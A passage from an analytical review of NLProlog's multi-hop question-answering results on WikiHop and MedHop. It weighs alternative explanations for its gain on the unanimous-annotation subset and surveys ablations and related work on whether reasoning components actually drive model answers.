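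| Accuracy (%) | Publisher (54 questions) | Developer (29) | Country (194) | Record label (283) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 66.67 | 65.52 | 53.09 | 68.90 |
| BiDAF with Sent2Vec | 75.93 | 68.97 | 61.86 | 75.62 |
| BiDAF with Sent2Vec, trained on all of WikiHop | 74.07 | 62.07 | 66.49 | 78.09 |
| FastQA | 62.96 | 62.07 | 57.21 | 70.32 |
| FastQA with Sent2Vec | 75.93 | 58.62 | 64.95 | 78.09 |
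| NLProlog | 83.33 | 68.97 | 77.84 | 79.51 |

NLProlog was the most accurate on three properties and tied with BiDAF on developer. Converted to question counts, its lead over the best neural result was 4 for publisher, 22 for country and 4 for record label, so most of its advantage came from questions about countries. On record labels, the largest group, it answered 225 questions correctly against 221 for the best neural models, a difference that could easily be chance.

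*Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree*, a 2019 paper on training models with written explanations, partially checks these results by running the published NLProlog code on the country questions three times. It reports an average accuracy of 74.57%, about three points below the original figure but eight points above the best neural result in the table.

Stronger neural models already existed. *Explore, Propose, and Assemble* (Jiang, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) lists five earlier systems that scored between 62.8% and 66.5% on the full validation set, and its own model reached 67.2%. These scores cover every property, so they can't be compared with those in the table. Weber and colleagues did not test any of these systems on their four properties, so their results don't show how NLProlog compares with the better neural models of its time.

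### The result on the unanimous subset

NLProlog's accuracy was 3.08 percentage points higher on the unanimous subset than on all the questions. BiDAF with Sent2Vec was 3.26 points less accurate on the subset, and FastQA with Sent2Vec was 3.63 points less accurate. These are micro-averages, which weight every question equally, so the country and record label properties count for much more than the other two.

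Weber and colleagues report only the changes, but the totals follow from the earlier table, assuming that the BiDAF version here is the one trained on each property separately:

| System | All 560 questions | Change | Unanimous subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLProlog | 78.8% | +3.08 points | 81.8% |
| BiDAF with Sent2Vec | 70.5% | −3.26 points | 67.3% |
| FastQA with Sent2Vec | 72.3% | −3.63 points | 68.7% |

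NLProlog's lead over BiDAF grew from about 8 points to 15, and its lead over FastQA from about 6 points to 13. Weber and colleagues do not report the size of the subset, the results for each property, or a test of statistical significance.

Weber and colleagues state their conjecture in one sentence at the end of their error analysis. They suggest that explicit reasoning "might" have caused the difference, and that it "could" have done so by making NLProlog less sensitive to query-text correlations. Their experiment tests neither guess directly. They did not check whether the neural models' wrong answers came from sentences that shared words with the question, or report how NLProlog performed on the subset without its rules. Other explanations are possible, including chance and a different mix of properties in the subset.

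### A warning from MedHop

In a second experiment in the same paper, NLProlog's advantage did not extend to new questions. The experiment used MedHop, which Welbl and colleagues built from medical research abstracts as a companion to WikiHop. Every question asks which of several drugs interacts with a given drug. The evidence typically links the two drugs through proteins that both affect, with the steps spread across different abstracts.

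On MedHop's 342 development questions, NLProlog scored 65.78%, compared with 52.63% for FastQA and 42.98% for BiDAF. On the 546 hidden test questions, NLProlog scored only 29.3%, compared with 23.1% for FastQA and 47.8% for BiDAF, although the FastQA and BiDAF test scores come from Welbl and colleagues, who used different implementations. Weber and colleagues could not inspect the test questions and did not find the cause of NLProlog's drop, but they note that FastQA's accuracy also dropped sharply.

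MedHop has a strong spurious correlation of its own, because some drugs interact with far more drugs than others do. Aspirin interacts with 743 drugs and isotretinoin with 34. Always choosing the candidate that was most often right in training scored 58.4% on the test questions, twice NLProlog's score. NLProlog's drop is therefore unlikely to come from relying too much on frequent answers, since that shortcut would still have worked. A high score on MedHop is also weak evidence of reasoning. The system built by Jiang and colleagues led the published results with 60.3%, less than two points above the frequency method. When they replaced the drug names with placeholders, it scored 41.6%.

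The 36-point drop on MedHop does not prove that the WikiHop results are wrong, because the two collections differ in subject and size, and Weber and colleagues trained embeddings for individual entities only on MedHop. But all of NLProlog's WikiHop results, including those on the unanimous subset, come from validation questions. Without a hidden-test score, we can't tell whether they would hold up better than the MedHop result did.

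### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

No one appears to have published a repeat of the comparison on the unanimous subset. The three later runs on country questions produced only an overall accuracy. The data for a repeat are available on the *WikiHop* page of Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. The page offers all 5,129 validation questions and has a field for the annotations. Researchers still use the collection. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026) tests whether language models answer WikiHop questions better after criticising their own first answers, but does not compare the models with a prover.

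Several other researchers have reported neural models' accuracy on questions marked "follows", and in each case it was higher than the models' overall accuracy. In *Neural Models for Reasoning over Multiple Mentions using Coreference*, Dhingra, Jin and colleagues (2018) tested two versions of a neural reader on the validation questions. The standard version scored 54.9% overall and 60.6% on questions marked "follows". The other version, which links mentions of the same person or thing, scored 56.0% and 61.4%.

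In two other studies, BiDAF itself scored higher on a subset of the questions than on the full set. Jiang and colleagues' baseline version scored 58.4% on all validation questions. Among those marked "follows", it scored 62.8% when the question needed several documents and 63.1% when one was enough. In Welbl and colleagues' original experiments, BiDAF scored 42.9% on the full test set and 49.7% on the validated test set, while FastQA scored 25.7% and 27.2%.

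These studies covered all the properties and did not require unanimous verdicts, so they do not contradict Weber and colleagues' result. But they show that neural models, including BiDAF, can gain at least as much as NLProlog did when the evidence is clear. An explanation of the 2019 result therefore has to account for why BiDAF and FastQA lost accuracy on these particular questions.

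## What else could explain the difference on the unanimous subset

The conjecture can explain the result only if BiDAF and FastQA relied on query-text correlations and those correlations pointed to the right answer less often on the unanimous subset than on the other questions. Weber and colleagues tested neither condition. The same pattern could come from chance, a larger share of country questions, errors in the official answers, or weaknesses in the two neural models that are unrelated to spurious correlations.

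Weber and colleagues do not report the subset's size, which matters for judging these explanations. The annotation statistics that Welbl and colleagues give for WikiHop as a whole imply that all three annotators agreed on about 42% of questions. If 59.8% of unanimous verdicts were "follows", as with majority verdicts, the subset held about a quarter of the 560 questions, or 140. People tend to agree most on the most common verdict, so 140 may be too low. If every unanimous verdict was "follows", the subset held about 240. The size can't be determined from the published changes, because no subset size reproduces all three of them from the totals in the accuracy table. Weber and colleagues may have used slightly different runs or counts for this comparison.

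A subset can score below the whole only if the remaining questions score above it. With 140 questions in the subset, the reported changes would imply these accuracies, which are calculations and not published results:

| System | 140 unanimous questions | Other 420 questions |
|---|---|---|
| NLProlog | 81.8% | 77.7% |
| BiDAF with Sent2Vec | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| FastQA with Sent2Vec | 68.7% | 73.5% |

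Both neural models would have scored four to five points lower on questions where every annotator found the answer in the texts than on questions where at least one annotator did not.

### Clear evidence usually helps neural models

Nearly all other results on WikiHop show the opposite pattern. The table below compares scores on all questions with scores on those whose answers annotators judged to follow from the texts. Besides studies already described, it includes *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension across Multiple Documents by Reasoning over Heterogeneous Graphs* (2019), which tests a neural model that connects documents, candidates and names in a graph. "Placeholders" refers to the masked version of WikiHop, which hides the candidates' names.

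| Method | Figures from | All questions (%) | Supported questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | Welbl and colleagues | 25.6 | 36.7 |
| Word matching, placeholders | same | 14.4 | 24.2 |
| Document-answer pairs | same | 36.7 | 41.7 |
| Most frequent answer | same | 38.8 | 44.2 |
| BiDAF | same | 42.9 | 49.7 |
| BiDAF, placeholders | same | 54.5 | 59.8 |
| FastQA | same | 25.7 | 27.2 |
| FastQA, placeholders | same | 35.8 | 38.0 |
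| Standard reader, 1,000 training questions | Dhingra and colleagues | 26.3 | 30.7 |
| Standard reader, 5,000 training questions | same | 33.6 | 38.2 |
| BiDAF baseline | Jiang and colleagues | 58.4 | 63.1 (one document), 62.8 (several) |
| Full three-part system | same | 67.2 | 72.9 (one), 73.5 (several) |
| Graph model | *Reasoning over Heterogeneous Graphs* | 68.1 | 67.8 (one), 71.0 (several) |

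The word-matching gain noted earlier is a problem for the conjecture. It was almost 10 points even with placeholders, so it does not depend on recognising particular names. A model that relied on shared words should therefore have done better on questions with clear evidence, at least across WikiHop as a whole.

Only the graph model's score on single-document questions fell, by just 0.3 points. That study also used a loose definition of support. Its two groups contain 4,670 of the 5,129 validation questions (91%), but only about 54% of the questions had a majority verdict of "follows".

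None of these groups is the same as the unanimous subset. Welbl and colleagues' figures come from their validated test set, and none of these studies required unanimous verdicts or looked separately at Weber and colleagues' four properties. Stricter agreement should make the evidence clearer, so it probably would not turn a gain into a loss. The restriction to four properties is a likelier reason for the difference.

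Research on a related task also suggests that neural models do better when people agree. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether a statement is definitely correct given a passage, definitely incorrect, or neither. WikiHop's annotators made nearly the same judgment about each official answer. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 human judgments for each of 4,645 examples. About two thirds came from this task, and the rest asked which of two events better explains how a story went from its beginning to its end. They measured disagreement by entropy:

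H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose answer i. Entropy is zero when all annotators agree and highest when they split evenly among the answers. Nie and colleagues sorted the examples by entropy and tested nine neural models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy fell from about 90% on the examples with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least.

Part of that fall is unavoidable, because the correct answer in their data is whatever most annotators chose. When annotators split almost evenly, the majority answer is close to random and no model can predict it reliably. WikiHop's official answers come from a database, so disagreement among annotators doesn't change them. Agreement could therefore affect accuracy much less on WikiHop, though nothing in these results suggests that the effect should reverse.

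The same research shows how uncertain a small panel's majority answer can be. For the inference task, Nie and colleagues chose examples on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. When they asked 100 more people, the majority answer changed for 25% of the examples from one collection and 32% from the other. In one example, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the first five annotators judged this to be definitely correct, but 93 of the next 100 judged it to be neither correct nor incorrect. Researchers still use the data to study disagreement; *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, checks whether a model's probabilities match the spread of human opinion.

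WikiHop had three annotators per question, so whether they were unanimous depended partly on chance. If 90% of potential annotators would judge that an answer follows, three chosen at random will all do so 73% of the time (0.9³). If only 70% would, all three will still do so 34% of the time. The unanimous subset therefore omits many questions with good evidence and includes some doubtful ones. This should shrink the difference between the subset and the other questions, so a real drop of four or five points would require a fairly strong effect.

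### How much chance could account for

Suppose that the annotators' verdicts had no connection with which questions each system got right. The subset would then be a random draw from the 560 questions, and each system's accuracy on it would still differ somewhat from its overall accuracy. The standard error gives the typical size of such a difference:

SE = √[ p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ]

Here p is the system's accuracy on all N = 560 questions and n is the size of the subset. The second fraction is the finite-population correction, which is needed because the subset is compared with a set that contains it. As n approaches 560, the two sets become identical and the difference in their accuracies must shrink to zero.

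The conjecture depends on the gap between NLProlog's change and a neural model's change. For BiDAF, this is 3.08 − (−3.26), or 6.34 points. Both systems answered the same questions, so chance can affect the gap only through questions that exactly one of them got right. Let c be the number that only NLProlog got right and b the number that only BiDAF got right. The formula for the gap replaces p(1 − p) with

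(b + c)/N − ((c − b)/N)²

NLProlog answered 441 questions correctly and BiDAF 395, so c − b is 46. Weber and colleagues found 55 questions that NLProlog got wrong and at least one neural model got right, so b is at most 55 and c at most 101. The standard error of the gap is largest when b and c take these maximum values, so they give the smallest possible size of the gap in standard errors.

| Assumed size of subset | Standard error of NLProlog's change | Largest standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors, at least |
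|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7 points | 4.7 points | 1.3 |
| 140 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 300 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant at about two standard errors. With 140 questions, each system's own change is only about one standard error. The gap between the two changes is stronger evidence because NLProlog's and BiDAF's scores moved in opposite directions, but chance could still produce a gap this large up to one time in ten. With 200 questions or more, chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

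FastQA's drop is only partly independent evidence. Its gap with NLProlog, 6.71 points, is similar to the other neural model's, but half of it comes from the same rise in NLProlog's accuracy. The two neural models also probably got many of the same questions right, since they read the text in similar ways and chose candidates by the same method.

### A different mix of properties

BiDAF scored 13.8 points lower on country questions than on record-label questions and FastQA 13.1 points lower, while NLProlog scored only 1.7 points lower. If the unanimous subset contained a larger share of country questions, both neural models would lose accuracy even if their accuracy on each kind of question stayed the same.

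In the full set, 35% of the questions are about countries and 51% about record labels. Suppose the shares in the subset were 60% and 40%, with no questions about publishers or developers, and that each system kept its usual accuracy on each property. BiDAF's expected accuracy would be 0.6 × 61.86 + 0.4 × 75.62, or 67.4%, compared with 70.5% on all questions. The same calculation for each system gives:

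| System | Change from the mix alone | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF with Sent2Vec | −3.2 points | −3.26 points |
| FastQA with Sent2Vec | −2.1 | −3.63 |
| NLProlog | −0.2 | +3.08 |

This hypothetical mix accounts for nearly all of BiDAF's drop and more than half of FastQA's, but no mix could produce NLProlog's rise together with the neural models' drop. For the mix alone to bring NLProlog to 81.8%, about 60% of the subset would have to be publisher questions. BiDAF and FastQA also did well on publisher questions, so their accuracy would rise too.

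However, the mix would leave much less for the conjecture to explain. The unexplained changes would be a rise of 3.3 points for NLProlog and a drop of 0.1 for BiDAF. With 140 questions, the remaining gap of 3.4 points is smaller than the largest standard error in the previous table, so a skewed mix and chance would be enough to explain the BiDAF comparison.

In a subset of 140, such a mix would mean that annotators were unanimous on 43% of the country questions but only 20% of the record-label questions. There is some reason to expect a difference in that direction. A building in a Russian city is certainly in Russia, but a singer with a contract with one record label may have released a particular album on another, so careful annotators might choose "likely" instead of "follows". This is speculation, and the mix could instead have shifted toward record-label questions. With 20% country questions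 and 80% record-label questions, BiDAF's expected accuracy would rise by 2.3 points, which would make its reported drop harder to explain.

Anyone could check this without running a model by counting the unanimous questions for each of the four properties. WikiHop's annotations are public, and each question includes its property.

### Wrong labels and second right answers

Welbl and colleagues found that some of the official answers in WikiHop are wrong or ambiguous. A system that reads the text correctly can be marked wrong on these questions, which can change a comparison between systems.

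Weber and colleagues chose properties that should have had a single right answer. Even so, in a quarter of the 55 errors they examined, or about 14 questions, they judged NLProlog's answer correct although the official answer was a different candidate. At least one neural model had given the official answer to each of these questions. If the subset excluded all 14, NLProlog's accuracy would rise from 78.8% to 80.8% (441 correct out of 546), and each neural model's would fall by up to 0.8 points. That would reproduce about two thirds of NLProlog's rise and a small part of the neural models' drop without any change in how the systems work.

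The effect may be smaller because Weber and colleagues looked only at questions where NLProlog missed the official answer and a neural model matched it. They did not count the opposite cases, in which NLProlog matched a doubtful official answer and a neural model gave a better one. Excluding those cases would lower NLProlog's accuracy.

The annotation also does little to remove questions with more than one right answer. Jiang and colleagues give the example of the Polsterberg Pumphouse, a pumping station in Germany. The question asks which administrative territory it is in, and the documents support both the Upper Harz, a group of mining towns, and the federal state of Lower Saxony, the official answer. Annotators saw only the documents leading to the official answer, so all three could have marked this question "follows" without considering the Upper Harz. Keeping only the unanimous questions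 can remove those whose official answer lacks support, but a system can still lose marks on the rest for choosing another supported answer.

The best potential evidence for the conjecture comes from questions whose official answers the text does not support. A system that matches such an answer may well be using a shortcut, and it would lose those marks on the unanimous subset. But the shortcut could be to favour names that were often right in training. So even if BiDAF and FastQA lost accuracy because a shortcut stopped working, this would not show that the shortcut was a correlation between query and text.

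### Weak neural baselines

BiDAF and FastQA were poorly suited to WikiHop because they ignore the list of candidate answers. Jiang and colleagues list eight systems with results on the full dataset, and BiDAF is the only one they mark as not using the candidates. Dhingra and colleagues say this is probably why their own models did so much better than BiDAF.

Weber and colleagues' correction, which uses Sent2Vec to pick a candidate, raised BiDAF's total across the four properties from 353 correct answers to 395 and FastQA's from 362 to 405. Each model gained more than seven points, twice as much as either lost on the unanimous subset. The correction can also fail for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. If BiDAF found the right sentence for the concert hall but returned "Saint Petersburg", the similarity method might match that to a country other than Russia. NLProlog scores every candidate directly,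 so it doesn't have this problem.

How these models were trained is another weakness. Welbl and colleagues joined all the documents in random order and trained the models to select the first mention of the right answer, which could be in a document irrelevant to the question. To fit BiDAF in memory, they also gave it a hidden size of only 20, which limits how much information it can represent about each word. Weber and colleagues reused these settings and trained the models in their main comparison on 267 to 2,305 questions.

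These weaknesses help explain why the neural models scored below NLProlog, but not why they lost accuracy on the subset. Welbl and colleagues' versions had the same weaknesses and still gained accuracy on the validated test set. Small training sets do not seem to be the cause either, since Dhingra and colleagues' reader gained more than four points on supported questions after training on only 1,000 examples. But those examples covered all of WikiHop's properties, so a model trained on a few hundred questions about a single property could behave differently.

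Training also involves randomness, and Weber and colleagues report one accuracy for each system without saying how much it varies between runs. When other researchers ran NLProlog three times on the country questions, its average accuracy was about three points below the published figure, a difference as large as its gain on the subset. Another set of runs might have produced a different pattern.

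Weber and colleagues did not test the stronger neural systems that already existed. One of these, an ensemble of graph models in *Reasoning over Heterogeneous Graphs*, scored 74.3% on WikiHop's test questions, just above the 74% that Welbl and colleagues report for a human reader. A year later, *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension across Documents with Path-based Graph Convolutional Network* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2020) reported an ensemble that exceeded human performance by 4.2%. These systems may also rely on shortcuts, despite their high accuracy. But a drop in accuracy for BiDAF and FastQA is weak evidence about neural models in general, because they were much weaker than others already available.

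### A comparison that would separate the explanations

A useful repeat would train NLProlog and several neural models that choose from the candidates on the same questions, with perhaps ten runs of each. It would report the number of unanimous questions and every system's accuracy on them, property by property. Annotators would also judge every candidate instead of only the official answer, so that a system could receive credit for any answer the texts support. The competing explanations predict different results:

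| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Chance | The gap shrinks towards zero with more questions and more runs |
| Mix of properties | The gap disappears within each property |
| Faulty or incomplete labels | The gap disappears when every supported answer counts as correct |
| Weak baselines | Neural models that choose from the candidates do not lose accuracy |
| Query-text correlations | The neural models' losses are concentrated where shared words point to a wrong answer |

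To test whether chance explains the gap, the researchers could shuffle the "unanimous" marks among questions about the same property thousands of times, recalculating the gap each time. The share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one would show how easily chance could produce it. Shuffling within each property keeps the mix of properties in the unanimous subset constant.

More questions would also help. Dhingra and colleagues compared their two readers on all 5,129 validation questions and found a difference of 1.1 points, which narrowly missed conventional significance (p = 0.057). If a quarter of those questions had unanimous verdicts, the subset would contain about 1,300. If NLProlog and a neural model disagreed on that subset as often as NLProlog and BiDAF could have on the original four properties, the standard error of the gap between them would be at most about 1.2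 points, and a gap of 6.3 points would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Using more questions would be hard, though, because NLProlog needs a separate model for each property, and many of WikiHop's 277 properties have few training questions.

To test the conjecture itself, the researchers could run the simple word-matching method on every question and compare each system's accuracy where word matching succeeds with its accuracy where it fails. If the conjecture is right, the difference should be larger for the neural models than for NLProlog, and word matching should fail more often on the unanimous subset than on the other questions. If word matching fails less often there, as it did on the validated test set, then reliance on shared words can't explain why the neural models lost accuracy, even if they rely on shared words more than NLProlog does.

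The repeat experiment should also test NLProlog without its rules. If that version gained just as much on the unanimous subset, the rules could not be the reason for the gain.

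## Do the rules do the work? Ablations and tests of the reasoning component

A system can contain a prover and still reach most of its answers by other means. Researchers can test for this with an ablation, in which they remove a component, retrain the system and measure the loss in accuracy. Weber and colleagues ran two ablations on NLProlog. One removed the rule templates, and the other removed the entity layer, a small trained network that adjusts the embeddings of names before the prover compares them.

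| Accuracy (%) | MedHop (342 questions) | Publisher (54) | Developer (29) | Country (194) | Record label (283) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full NLProlog | 65.78 | 83.33 | 68.97 | 77.84 | 79.51 |
| Without rules | 64.33 | 83.33 | 68.97 | 74.23 | 74.91 |
| Without the entity layer | 37.13 | 68.52 | 41.38 | 72.16 | 64.66 |

Removing the rules made no difference on publisher and developer questions and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.6 points on the rest. Across the four WikiHop properties, the number of correct answers fell from 441 out of 560 to 421. Removing the entity layer cut it to 372. Weber and colleagues concluded that much of NLProlog's reasoning consists of moving the embeddings of related names close together, as in the concert hall proof.

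### What a prover does without rules

Without rules, the prover can't break a goal into smaller goals. It can only compare the goal with one stored triple at a time. If match scores multiply, a candidate c for the concert hall question gets the score

S(c) = max [ s(country, sentence) × s(hall, e₁) × s(c, e₂) ],

where the maximum runs over all triples (e₁, sentence, e₂). Nothing in this formula combines two sentences. Yet this version answered 75.2% of the WikiHop questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for BiDAF with Sent2Vec and 72.3% for FastQA with Sent2Vec. The full NLProlog had led BiDAF by 46 questions, and 26 of those remained without any rules. Its lead over FastQA shrank from 36 questions to 16. The rules therefore account for only about half of NLProlog's advantage. Even that estimate is rough, because the 3.6-point loss on country questions is about as large as the gap between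 the published accuracy and the average of three later runs.

An ablation can also understate what a component does. When researchers retrain a system without its rules, the entity layer can take over what the rules used to do, so an unchanged score on publisher questions doesn't prove that the full system never used a rule to answer them. But the entity layer may also be useful for tasks other than replacing rules, such as matching "St. Petersburg" to "Saint Petersburg".

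Removing both components at once would help to separate these effects. If the rules mattered much more without the entity layer, they would be a working alternative that the full system seldom needs. Weber and colleagues do not report this test. Two of the three example proofs they print come from the version without the entity layer, so those two are a poor guide to how the full system usually reached its answers.

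De Jong and Sha found with their artificial datasets that training can favour direct matching over rules, and that more data did not solve this problem. In one series, which used a rule with two conditions, they raised the number of entities from 50 to 800. The prover's score for predicting facts rose from 0.71 to 0.81, but the prover recovered the rule in at most 2% of runs. They had even supplied templates of the right form, so the prover only had to fill in the relations.

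### A shortcut inside the proof

Wrong entity matches also caused about half of the 55 NLProlog errors that Weber and colleagues examined, mainly through heuristics such as choosing a record label from the artist's own country.

That heuristic relies on a spurious correlation. Artists often sign with a record label in their own country, so an artist's country helps predict the label. But two Swedish singers can be signed to different Swedish labels, and their country doesn't indicate which label signed which singer. A system that chooses a record label based on the artist's country is using a shortcut, even if the choice appears as a step in a proof.

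It is less clear whether this is the kind of query-text correlation described in the 2019 conjecture. NLProlog gives a name the same embedding whatever the documents contain, so the association between an artist and a country's labels must come largely from training. The documents supply the sentence that completes the proof. A model could therefore make this error even if words shared by the query and the documents did not mislead it.

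The analysis covers only 55 of the 119 WikiHop questions that NLProlog got wrong, so it doesn't show how common the heuristic was. Weber and colleagues also did not check how many of NLProlog's correct answers came from it. Choosing a Swedish label for a Swedish singer will often be right, and those answers count toward accuracy.

### Modules that leave their work to others

Other structured systems have the same weakness. If training rewards only the final answer, a flexible component can take over work meant for the others. Neural module networks, for example, turn a sentence into a small program and run it with trained components called modules. For "All the dogs are black", one module is meant to find the dogs in a picture, another to select the black ones, a third to count each group and a fourth to compare the counts. The program explains the answer only if each module does the job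 its name describes.

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked this on NLVR2, a dataset of pairs of photographs, each with a sentence to judge true or false. For 536 examples, annotators drew boxes around the objects each module should have selected. The researchers scored the modules' selections by F1, which is high only if a module selects most of the right objects and few wrong ones. The best possible score was 0.89, because the network could choose only from boxes an object detector had proposed.

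The most accurate network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, close to the 71.7% of a neural model without modules, but its modules scored 0.11. Subramanian and colleagues had supplied the correct program for every sentence, so the low score was due to the modules themselves.

Much of the problem came from the counting module. It received the objects' visual features as well as the earlier modules' selection, so it could learn to find the objects itself. In one example, the module for finding objects gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but the counting module still returned the correct number, three. In a separate failure, on a sentence about llamas eating, the module for finding llamas selected none of them. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the embedding of "llamas" also carried information from "eating", so the module was in effect searching for eating llamas.

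### Facts that make little difference

Explicit facts can also go unused. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, like the ones NLProlog extracts from text. Raman, Chan and colleagues (*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, 2020) studied two neural models, RN and MHGRN, that answer common-sense questions by combining the question's text with paths through such a graph. They trained the models with the intact graph, froze them, and corrupted the whole graph before testing. The table gives accuracy for RN first and MHGRN second.

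| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (a text-only model) | 53.4 | 62.0 |
| Intact | 56.9 / 57.2 | 66.8 / 68.0 |
| Relations swapped between facts | 53.4 / 53.4 | 67.0 / 67.3 |
| Each relation replaced by an implausible one | 53.4 / 52.2 | 66.8 / 67.6 |
| Facts rewired to unrelated entities | 53.4 / 52.2 | 66.6 / 67.0 |
| All but ten facts deleted | 52.2 / 51.0 | 66.8 / 67.6 |
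| Relations replaced by a trained program | 55.2 / 55.5 | 67.3 / 67.7 |

On OpenBookQA, no corruption lowered either model's score by more than one point. When Raman and colleagues replaced the graph's entire contribution with zeros, the models still scored 64.8% and 66.4%, well above the text-only model. More than half of the graph's apparent benefit therefore did not depend on its facts at test time. Training with the graph may have improved how the models handled the text.

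On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the simple corruptions eliminated the benefit of the graph, so the models did depend on its contents. The trained program preserved about half of the benefit, but it had learned to choose replacements that kept accuracy high. Its result shows that a graph can help a model even when it makes little sense to people, not that the model ignores the graph.

Neither model builds a proof. Each turns the graph into numbers and combines them with numbers from the text, so it can still reach an answer when the necessary facts are missing from the graph. A prover with exact matching would have found no proof without those facts. The experiment is therefore a warning about systems that combine a neural network with a store of facts. It applies only indirectly to NLProlog, which can reach an answer without the necessary facts through soft matching.

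Newer systems, in which a language model queries a graph step by step, can also answer without the evidence. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the FoG*, tested several on GTSQA, a set of questions that lists the facts supporting each answer. One system, PoG, answered 39.3% of the questions correctly, although the graph returned the right answer for only 35.7%. At least 9.2% of its correct answers must therefore have come from somewhere else, such as the language model's memory. Another system, KG-R1, was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, but it still failed to retrieve 46% of the supporting facts.

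### Training a model to give its reasons

Another approach trains a single neural network to produce the reasoning steps as well as the answer. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, tested whether this prevents shortcuts. Their model learned up to three tasks: giving the answer, marking the sentences that support it, and listing the supporting facts as triples.

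Ho and colleagues studied a shortcut based on position. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, a multi-hop collection built from Wikipedia and Wikidata, the needed information is often in a paragraph's first sentence, so a model can learn to favour that sentence regardless of its content. To disrupt this pattern, they added one or two harmless sentences to each paragraph. Separately, they changed the questions, for example from "Who was born first?" to "Who was born later?", or asked only one step of a longer question. The table shows how much of its exact-match score the model lost.

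| Training tasks | One unrelated sentence added | Two sentences added, unrelated one first | Questions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 13.4% | 19.0% | 48.5% |
| Answer and sentences | 11.0% | 17.6% | 53.0% |
| Answer and triples | 7.7% | 13.1% | 54.8% |
| All three | 8.9% | 14.5% | 53.6% |

Training on triples made the model less sensitive to position, which is direct evidence that learning explicit steps can weaken a shortcut. But the benefit did not carry over to the changed questions, where the model trained only on answers lost the least. Results on a smaller set of HotpotQA questions were also inconsistent. Training on all three tasks increased the loss from 3.0% to 5.1% when Ho and colleagues added an unrelated sentence, but reduced it from 4.0% to 1.3% when they added a related one. This set had only 3,671 training questions, and the model listed all the triples correctly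 for just 6.4% of the test questions, so it had hardly learned the steps.

The weak link between steps and answers helps to explain the result on changed questions. On the changed 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, the model trained on all three tasks listed the right triples 6,450 times, but answered correctly in only 37.5% of those cases. When its triples were wrong, it answered correctly 30.7% of the time (calculated from the published counts). The network predicts triples and answers side by side, so its answer can contradict its triples. In NLProlog, by contrast, the answer has to come from a proof, although the proof may rest on a bad match.

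Language models that write out their steps before answering might avoid this problem, since they produce the answer from text that includes those steps. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested this with two small language models in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*. They used rules to construct reasoning steps for existing questions, so that they could check every step. One set of training examples paired correct steps with correct answers, and the other paired deliberately wrong steps with the same answers.

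Correct steps led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems, and training on wrong steps did not consistently reduce accuracy. For example, when asked where else Morus Hasratyan worked while employed at Haigazian University, a model trained on wrong steps cited a job at an air force college from several years earlier, then gave the right answer, the History Museum of Armenia. It must have found the answer some other way. The models had between one and two billion parameters, and steps and answers may be more closely connected in larger models.

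### What supervision and constraints can change

A failed test of this kind is evidence against only one implementation. The same component may pass if researchers train it on its own task or stop other components from doing that task. In de Jong and Sha's artificial datasets, changing the training procedure was enough for a prover to learn rules it had almost always missed.

Subramanian and colleagues made similar repairs to their module networks. They replaced the flexible counting module with a simpler one that had no access to the objects' visual features. They also removed information about other words from each module's input, and trained the modules for finding and filtering on labelled objects from another dataset. Together these changes raised the modules' F1 score from 0.11 to 0.47, while accuracy fell from 71.2% to 68.7%. The modules still made many mistakes, but their outputs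 matched their names much better.

The researchers repeated the experiment on DROP, a collection of questions about paragraphs that often require counting, comparing or arithmetic. Here they measured how much probability a module gave to the correct parts of the paragraph, using a score for which lower is better:

I = −Σ log pᵢ

The sum runs over the correct passages, and pᵢ is the total probability that the module assigns to the words of passage i. Extra training on the numbers and dates that some modules should find lowered the average from 11.2 to 6.5. The network's answer F1 rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7, so improving the modules did not always reduce accuracy.

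The extra training also helped with new kinds of questions. Subramanian and colleagues trained a network on questions that require a maximum or a "greater than" comparison and tested it on ones that require a minimum or "less than". They supplied the correct programs in both cases. Supervising the modules raised the F1 score for answers from 32.3 to 78.3. This is the best evidence here that a reasoning component can make a system less dependent on patterns in its training questions, provided the component works as intended. But on NLVR2, in three tests with longer programs or new combinations of modules, the more faithful networks did no better than the others, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

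Rewards can have a similar effect on systems that query a graph. Sun and colleagues generated training questions along with the facts needed to answer them, and rewarded a language model for retrieving those facts. Adding this reward to the same training raised the share of supporting facts retrieved on GTSQA from 51.4% to 58.6%, and accuracy from 47.0% to 50.5%. When the researchers rewarded every retrieval of a supporting fact instead of only the first, the share of queries that fetched a known fact again rose from 8.6% to 29.4%. Even with the better reward, the model missed about two fifths of the supporting facts, and retrieving a fact doesn't prove that the answer depended on it.

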